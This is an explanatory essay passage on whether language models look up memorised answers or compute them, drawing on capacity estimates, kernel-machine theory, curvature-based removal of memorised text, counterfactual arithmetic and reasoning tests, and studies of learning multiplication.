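
where *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the answers fill. Memorising takes about 36 epochs if they fill a tenth of it and nearly 3,000 if they fill half. A network that is nearly full therefore memorises so slowly that it may find the rule first. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size at which memorising became the faster of the two.

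For a language model, the result depends on how long the numbers are. The next table assumes a model with 8 billion parameters that stores 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives a capacity of about 29 billion bits.

| Numbers to be added | Possible sums | Bits for all answers | Compared with the model's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 1 million | 11 million | 0.04% |
| Up to four digits | 100 million | 1.4 billion | 5% |
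| Up to five digits | 10 billion | 180 billion | 6 times |
| Up to ten digits | 10^20 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 120 billion times |

A model of this size could store a complete table of sums for four-digit numbers but not for five-digit numbers, whichever capacity estimate we use. So if it gets nearly all five-digit sums right, it can't be looking up whole answers. For numbers below 1,000, a complete table would fit, so storage limits don't rule out lookup. Researchers have examined language models most closely on these smaller sums.

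By the same arithmetic, the addition circuit that Nikankin's team found in Llama 3 could store the answers to all 501,501 sums with a total of at most 1,000. It has only 3,200 neurons, but each neuron has three lists of 4,096 weights, so the circuit has about 39 million weights. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold about 140 million bits, and the answers take up only 5 million. The small number of neurons is therefore not a strong argument against stored answers. The better evidence that Llama doesn't store those sums separately comes from switching neurons off.

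Counting also provides little evidence about the blending and narrow-rules versions of the lookup-table view, because neither requires an entry for every problem. For example, ten rules about last digits apply to numbers of any length. Counting does not rule out a table of the 100 one-digit sums combined with a procedure for carrying, either.

Limited storage capacity rules out the literal lookup-table view for a model's training text as a whole. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens has room for one bit per 350 tokens. It can't have kept more than a tiny part of that text word for word, and whatever else it learned must take a more compact form.

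### What models recite word for word

Language models do, however, memorise a tiny part of their training data. They sometimes reproduce it verbatim, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*. The usual test is to give a model the beginning of a passage from its training text and see whether it continues with exactly the same tokens. A 48-token match is very unlikely to be luck. According to Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, a surprisingly large share of ordinary chatbot conversations contain substantial recitations.

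Models also have to store many facts separately, because no rule produces them. A Google DeepMind team that studied how language models recall facts points out that knowing LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A model that answers such questions reliably must be using something equivalent to a lookup table, whatever its circuits look like.

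The team had traced one such task in a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, were enough to find the sport of each of 1,500 athletes from the athlete's name. The researchers could not break this process into meaningful steps. They argue that there may be none, since a lookup table has no inner structure.

They also point out that, for any finite list of inputs, one can describe every neuron as a lookup table of its responses, and the whole network as a sum of those tables. This description also fits a network that generalises, so it is no evidence of memorisation, just as a list of a pocket calculator's sums is no evidence that the calculator memorised them.

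Many tasks lie between pure memorisation and a general rule. To form English plurals, a model can usually add an "s", but it has to memorise exceptions such as "children". The team calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb". It resembles the mixture in the narrow-rules version, but here the task itself requires the mixture. Finding a table in such a case therefore doesn't show that the model has failed to learn something better.

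### Are networks weighted sums of their training examples?

The best theoretical argument for the blending version is in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020). A kernel machine keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them. Its answer is a sum over the examples, in which the more similar ones usually count for more. Domingos says this method "simply memorizes the data" and claims that deep networks are approximately equivalent to it.

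The proof follows what happens during training. Each step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, and this also changes the output for every other input *x*. How much a training example *x*ᵢ changes that output depends on two things: how strongly the loss on the example pushes the weights, and how similarly the outputs for *x* and *x*ᵢ respond to a change in the weights. If the steps are very small, adding them all up gives

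*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) − Σᵢ ∫ *L*ᵢ′(*t*) × (∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)) d*t*,

where *f*₀ is the untrained model's output and *L*ᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss on example *i* changes with the model's output for it. The product of the two gradients measures similarity. Two inputs are similar, in this sense, if the same changes to the weights affect both outputs in the same way.

The formula is correct, but it applies to general rules as well as to blends. For example, suppose a model has a single weight *w* and outputs *w* × *x*. It starts at *w* = 0 and trains on one example, with input 1 and correct output 2, until *w* = 2. Given the input 3, it then outputs 6. In Domingos's terms, the similarity of 3 to the training example is 3 × 1 = 3, training on that example raised the weight by 2 in total, and 3 × 2 = 6. The output is a weighted copy of the only training example. Yet the model doubles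 every number correctly, including numbers nothing like 1, so by any reasonable standard it has an algorithm for doubling.

Domingos's formula explains how training produced an output, but not the steps by which the finished network computes that output. If it did describe those steps, we would have to conclude that the circle network only blends examples, since that network also learned by a form of gradient descent.

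Domingos also acknowledges that the weights in his sum depend on the new input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine gives each training example a fixed weight. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer the form with the integral, in which the similarity measure changes throughout training. They still take seriously the practical implication that if networks compare new inputs with old ones, they should do badly on inputs far from their training data. Their networks extrapolated perfectly in simple tasks, but in a harder one, recovering a shape from its outline, they failed on shapes too different from the training examples.

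Others have extended the theorem to more realistic training. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for networks of finite size trained in finite steps. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), Guo, He and Morel cover several training methods that developers use, including Adam. They conclude that a network has a kind of memory, from which it retrieves and combines stored features. But they emphasise that the similarity measure adapts to the data during training, and that good generalisation depends on how well that measure fits the new inputs.

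A learned similarity measure can contain the algorithm. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained a kernel machine on arithmetic modulo 61. It fitted its training examples perfectly from the start but got almost no unseen problems right. The researchers then repeatedly worked out which features of the input most affected its answers, gave those features more weight in the similarity measure, and fitted the machine again. Accuracy on unseen problems showed no apparent improvement for about eight rounds, then jumped to 100 per cent.

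That machine always answered by comparing inputs with its training examples, and it used neither a neural network nor gradient descent. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that such a machine, with the features it had learned, carries out the same Fourier procedure as the small networks. So a system that blends examples can also be following an algorithm.

The blending version therefore needs a definition of similarity. If similarity means surface resemblance, such as shared words or nearby numbers, the claim is false for the circle network. If similarity can be any measure that training can produce, the claim is true of nearly every network, including those with perfect algorithms, so it can't help determine how language models work.

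### Removing what few texts use

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to separate memorised text from general abilities inside a language model. They used loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A small change in the weights raises the loss a lot in a direction of high curvature but hardly at all in a flat direction.

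For a single memorised passage, some directions are sharply curved because reciting the passage depends on precise values of certain weights. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose there are 1,000 passages, and each has its own direction with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Averaged over all the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of only 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 5 for every passage has an average of 5. Removing the directions that are flattest on average should therefore remove memorised passages while keeping the directions that many texts depend on.

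The researchers tested this mainly on OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters and publicly available training data. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through it to estimate the average curvature, and split each weight matrix they edited into pieces:

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ.

Here *v*ⱼ is a pattern in the inputs to the matrix, *u*ᵢ is a pattern in the gradients at its output, and *C*ᵢⱼ is how much of that combination the matrix contains. If λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strong *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are in the data, the curvature of the piece is roughly λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues kept the pieces with the highest curvature, up to 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest, in only three of the model's 32 MLP layers.

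Before the edit, the model recited 99.9 per cent of a set of training passages exactly, and afterwards it recited 3.4 per cent. The researchers had chosen passages that the model had memorised, so the first figure doesn't show how much of its training data it can recite. On famous historical quotations, which they had not used in developing the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. An earlier method, which needs examples of the text it is supposed to remove, left 60 per cent of the quotations intact. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

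Its effect on other abilities varied widely.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell less for common kinds of facts. It hardly changed on questions about a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent on questions about who runs a company.

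The gap between mathematics and recitation is probably smaller than it looks, because exact-match scoring is hardest on long answers, as it was in the addition tests. A model with a 93 per cent chance of getting each token right would recite only about 3 per cent of 48-token passages correctly. The high scores for logic also call for some caution, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps. In one example, the edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as false, which the original model had got wrong. But it grouped the terms wrongly and miscalculated one of them. Its answer was still right because its version had the form "A and False", which is false whatever A is.

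### Stored sums or rarely used machinery

A word problem shows what the edit did to arithmetic. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model calculated that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, then added 20, 80 and 160. The original got 260 and the edited model got 220. The edited model's plan and multiplications were correct, and its only error was in the final addition. Merullo and colleagues say that not all of the edited model's answers stayed so close to the original's.

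One explanation is that OLMo-2 had memorised its sums, so an edit that removes memorised text removed them too. The model would have had plenty of room for them, since all the sums of numbers below 1,000 would take up a tiny part of a model this size. The other explanation is that the model calculates, but with precise machinery that it uses for few texts. Merullo and colleagues consider both possible. They mention the heuristic neurons and the helix found in other models, and say they can't tell from their results which kind of structure the edit damaged.

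The experiment can't distinguish between them because average curvature measures how widely the model uses a direction, not how general the computation is. If only one text in a thousand contains a sum, a perfect addition algorithm could have the same low average curvature as a memorised passage. Even the circle procedure might have low average curvature in a language model that rarely used it.

Measuring the curvature again on text full of different sums might settle the question. If all the sums share the same machinery, its curvature should add up to a high value. If the model stores each sum separately, the curvature should stay spread over many flat directions.

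Until someone does this, the evidence from other models favours calculation. In Llama 3.1, the same 28 neurons help add plain numbers, months and hours, which separately stored answers would not explain. But OLMo-2 is a different model and may have memorised the easiest sums while calculating the rest.

On either explanation, how a language model does arithmetic may be poor evidence of how it does other tasks. Researchers study arithmetic because the right answers are known and small networks can learn it, not because it is typical of what language models do. In this experiment, arithmetic depended much more on rarely used directions than logical reasoning did. A language model could therefore look up every sum and still follow an argument by a general procedure, or it could add perfectly and still rely on shortcuts in other tasks.

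## What models do on problems unlike their training data

Researchers can test what a language model does without looking inside it, so they can study closed commercial models and many tasks besides arithmetic. Such tests couldn't detect a complete table of answers, as Block's conversing machine shows, but no real model has one. A model that depends on stored answers should do worse on problems that rarely or never occurred in its training text.

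### Early tests, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue the text five times. Four continuations gave the numbers seven, six, ten and five, and the other drifted into a story without answering. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum and argued that no model trained purely on text could. The general claim failed the same year, when GPT-3 got nearly all two-digit sums right. The test was harsh even for GPT-2, since several continuations read like fiction, in which characters can get sums wrong.

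Another way to look for stored answers is to compare a model's accuracy on common and rare numbers. A procedure for multiplying should work about as well for 23 as for 24, however often each occurs in the training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text, then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 per cent of the products right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. On addition problems, it got 88.2 per cent right and the gap was smaller, at 16.8 points.

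We would expect this gap if GPT-J had stored many products and some had appeared more often than others in its training text. But Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the gap, and common numbers, such as 2 and 10, also tend to be easy ones. A model with a general procedure might show a gap too, if it had learned some numbers poorly. The circle network, for example, had to learn each number's position from examples, and a badly placed number would spoil every calculation that used it. Poorly learned numbers are unlikely to explain most of GPT-J's gap, though, because even the rare numbers in the test occurred millions of times in the training text, and the same numbers caused much less trouble in addition. GPT-J probably relied on stored results far more for products than for sums.

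The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades into years, when GPT-J had eight examples in the prompt. It got 99.6 per cent right. The task only requires writing a zero after the number, a very narrow rule, but one that works for every number.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the developers of Minerva, the Google model that Grunewald cites, looked directly for stored answers. They searched the model's training data and altered twenty problems that it had solved. They also discarded every solution that closely resembled the official one, and accuracy did not fall much.

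The search covered the mathematical web pages but not the scientific papers, which made up as large a share of the extra training. A model could also pass the test with slightly altered problems by storing a template for each kind of problem, with blanks for the numbers. The checks therefore count against the literal version of the lookup-table view but not against the narrow-rules version.

A less prominent result in the same paper is easier to interpret. The largest version of Minerva, which has 540 billion parameters, got more than 80 per cent of ten-digit additions right. A model of that size could not store the answers to all such sums, so it must have worked on parts of the numbers.

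### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of a task instead of its numbers. One test was addition in bases other than 10. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 27 + 35 = 63. Someone who understands column addition can adapt by changing one number in the procedure.

GPT-4 answered 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. It was also asked which number follows a given one in each base, to check that it had understood the instruction.

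| Base | Next number | Sums, no steps requested | Sums, steps requested | Steps and 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. It evidently had no single addition procedure that it could reliably adapt to different bases, but it may still have had one for base ten. A pocket calculator gets every base-9 sum with a carry wrong, even though it computes its answers rather than looking them up. A model that finds last digits on a circle with period 10, as Llama 3.1 does, would need a different circle for base 9.

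The last column is evidence that GPT-4 doesn't just look up stored answers. Sixteen examples are too few to supply a table of base-9 sums, yet they raised its score from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent, so GPT-4 must already have been able to carry out much of the procedure. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite. They also concede that some bases may be inherently harder, since base 11, for example, has an extra digit.

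GPT-4 did worse on chess. It classified four-move openings as legal or illegal with 87.8 per cent accuracy, but this fell to 53.6 per cent when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. GPT-4 still correctly identified where those pieces stood, and the rules for moving them hadn't changed, so it seems to have relied on which openings are usual rather than on an ability to apply the rules to a given position.

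Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite a similar result for planning. At best, GPT-4 solved 35.6 per cent of a set of puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. When researchers consistently replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated ones but kept the puzzles' structure the same, GPT-4 solved none without a worked example and 2 per cent with one.

*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and others trained a language model on New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable routes, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its internal state included flyovers and streets that don't exist. When the prompt mentioned closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. A large collection of local rules would behave like this, working on the usual roads and failing when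 a driver has to leave them.

GPT-4's 2023 scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do. The base test is still in use, for example in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), which includes sums in the same five bases in a newer dataset.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) also tested models on altered problems, but used far more than Minerva's twenty. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, and gave these to 25 models.

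Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range of scores on the new ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions were in the training data, in which case part of the original scores came from stored answers. That part can't have been large for every model, because the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.

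They also emphasise that models' scores varied between tests, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Much of this variation could be chance. Across 50 tests of this length, the scores of a model with an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right would typically range from about 71 to 89.

In another experiment, researchers added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and the small Llama 3 model both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the score of one small model, Phi-3-mini, by more than 65 per cent, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested, also scored significantly lower with them.

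Pupils might make the same mistake, because the numbers in school problems are nearly always there to be used. But Llama 3 did no better when the prompt included eight solved problems whose solutions didn't use such remarks. This is good evidence that the models used narrow rules to turn phrases into operations, such as treating "five of them were smaller" as a subtraction. It isn't evidence that they looked up the answers, because both models correctly worked out 44 + 58 + 83, which was the wrong sum for this question and so unlikely to be stored with it.

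Accuracy also fell when the researchers added conditions that changed the answer. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. Harder versions add a further price cut after 25 minutes and then a discount on large bills. Mirzadeh and colleagues see the decline as a sign of pattern matching, but any method with some chance of error at each step will do worse on longer problems.

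### Multiplying longer numbers

Longer numbers are a stricter test than new numbers of the same length, because the number of possible problems soon exceeds what any model can store. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. They then gave GPT-3 extra training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, none larger than three digits by three or four digits by two. It then did almost perfectly on unseen problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones.

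Researchers continued training GPT-3 for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether it would grok. Its accuracy on larger numbers never rose. This is weaker evidence against grokking than it seems, because the run made about 60 passes over the data, while the circle network made thousands before its accuracy jumped. The circle network also improved only on new pairs of familiar numbers, a kind of problem GPT-3 already got right.

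GPT-3's wrong answers to multiplication problems were often partly right, and Dziri and colleagues could predict which parts would be right. A model can often get the first and last digits right without learning to multiply, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits.

### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

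Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared a small transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with one that didn't. Each digit of a product depends on several pairs of digits and on a carry. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, and *r*ₖ is the carry out of column *k*, then

*t*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ + *r*ₖ₋₁, where the sum covers all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*.

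The last digit of *t*ₖ is the digit to write, and the rest is the carry. The calculation of 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 goes as follows.

| Column, from the right | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
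| 7 | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 8 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When two numbers are added, each column of the answer depends on only two digits and a carry. When they are multiplied, the middle columns depend on digits from across both numbers, plus a carry that itself depends on the earlier columns. Bai and colleagues call these long-range dependencies.

Researchers trained a network with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products, about one in a thousand of those possible. With ordinary training, on questions and answers alone, it got about 81 per cent of the digits right but only about 1 per cent of the complete answers. The errors were concentrated in the middle of the eight-digit answers. If they had been spread evenly and independently over all eight digits, about 18 per cent of the answers would have been right. The network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the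 leftmost one, then the third from the right, but it never learned the other four.

Bai and colleagues conclude that training got stuck at a solution that small changes to the weights could not improve. A likely reason is that including one more product barely helps. In column 4, a network that left out only 3×1 would get a total of 46 instead of 49, and write 6 instead of 9. The last digit stays almost unpredictable until the network includes nearly all the products it needs, so the loss provides little signal for training.

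The same kind of network could learn the task when the training data initially included the intermediate steps. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted a few more tokens of these steps, until only the question and the answer were left. The network then got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps. In its first layer, attention heads pick out pairs of digits and store information about each pair at various positions in the text. Heads in the second layer collect the information needed for the current column. The network also represents digits by Fourier features with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as language models do.

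A simpler remedy also worked. Bai and colleagues trained the network to predict each column's total as well as the answer, and it reached 99 per cent without ever seeing the working. So the architecture could hold a procedure for multiplying all along, and ordinary training failed to find it. A network with 12 layers did no better than the small one. (Bai and colleagues say that scaling does not help, but they also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 per cent.)

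*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the way people write numbers. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid instead of a line of text, each step needs only nearby entries, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The two papers differ on whether the difficulty comes from multiplication itself or from the format. On either account, a network's failure to learn multiplication from text does not show that it can only store answers.

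### What written-out reasoning changes

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. Communications of the ACM gives the example of asking a model for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". A group led by Mor Geva found that models readily identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, but may do so too late for the remaining layers to find his mother. Larger models had the same problem because they tended to use the first half of their layers to find the first fact, however many layers they had.

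If the model first writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder", that sentence becomes part of its input, and the model can use all its layers for the next fact. It can repeat this until it reaches its maximum input length.

Small lookups can add up to a long procedure, which matters a great deal to the lookup-table question. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to multiply by writing out very small steps. To multiply 5847 by 2, the model starts with the last digit, recalls that 7 × 2 = 14, writes down 4 and notes a carry of 1. For the next digit, it recalls that 4 × 2 = 8, adds the carry and writes 9. It continues until it reaches 11,694. Each step requires only a fact from a small table or a simple operation on the notes, but the same steps work for a number of any length that fits in the input.

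A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite table of rules and a tape to write on. At each step, it looks up in the table what to do with the symbol in front of it. With a suitable table and enough tape, it can run any algorithm. So even if every step of a language model's computation were a lookup, that would not show that the model could only return stored answers.

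In practice, the model has to choose the right small step every time, and small chances of error add up, as they do with the digits of a long answer. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 100 steps correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37 per cent. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on multiplication problems with the working written out, and it still failed on larger numbers than it had seen. Ben Slama and Armetta report that breaking the work into simpler tasks and teaching those first helps a model generalise.

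Asking a model to write out its steps can even make its answers worse. PaLM-2, a Google model, got 98.7 per cent of ordinary two-digit sums right when it was not asked for steps, but only 82.2 per cent when it was. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorised the answers without knowing how to derive them. There are few enough two-digit sums to memorise, and a model that normally used the written procedure should not become less accurate when it writes the procedure down.

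A chatbot may also pass a calculation to a separate program. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models can multiply long numbers but may use such tools to do it. A correct answer from one of these systems is therefore no evidence about what its weights contain, unless the test rules out tools.

### New proofs and changed questions

A model may have seen something similar to an altered school problem in training, but this is much less likely for a proof that nobody had found before. The training text can't contain a proof that didn't exist yet, so the literal version of the lookup-table view is false for any system that produces a new one. This holds even if the general method comes from elsewhere, because the system still has to construct the proof.

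Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, describes further results from November. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that blowup can occur in the Navier-Stokes equations with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

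A system of this kind can make progress by proposing many combinations of known techniques and discarding the ones that fail. The checker makes this much more effective because it catches mistakes that would otherwise accumulate. But it can only reject bad steps, so the model still has to propose good ones often enough, since there are far too many possible proofs to try blindly. The model may do so with general procedures, a very large stock of narrower techniques, or both.

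New proofs are harder to reconcile with more specific limits that critics have proposed. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models can interpret and compare what they have learned but can't apply it to a new kind of problem. A proof of an open problem looks like a clear counterexample. The researchers could reply that such a proof is still extrapolation from training data, directed by the prompt. But if extrapolation can produce proofs like these, being restricted to it isn't much of a limit on what models can do.

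A model that solves hard problems may still be unreliable on simple ones. Communications of the ACM reported that even switching the order of items in a query could produce a different and sometimes wildly wrong answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the magazine that people have called this "jagged intelligence".

A model can answer variants of a question inconsistently without having memorised the original. A model with a 97 per cent chance of getting each try right would get five in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. To tell a gap in a model's knowledge from an occasional slip, researchers would have to test repeats of the same question separately from variants of it. A model that lacks a rule should keep failing on the same variant, while one that applies a general procedure unreliably should sometimes fail and sometimes succeed on it.
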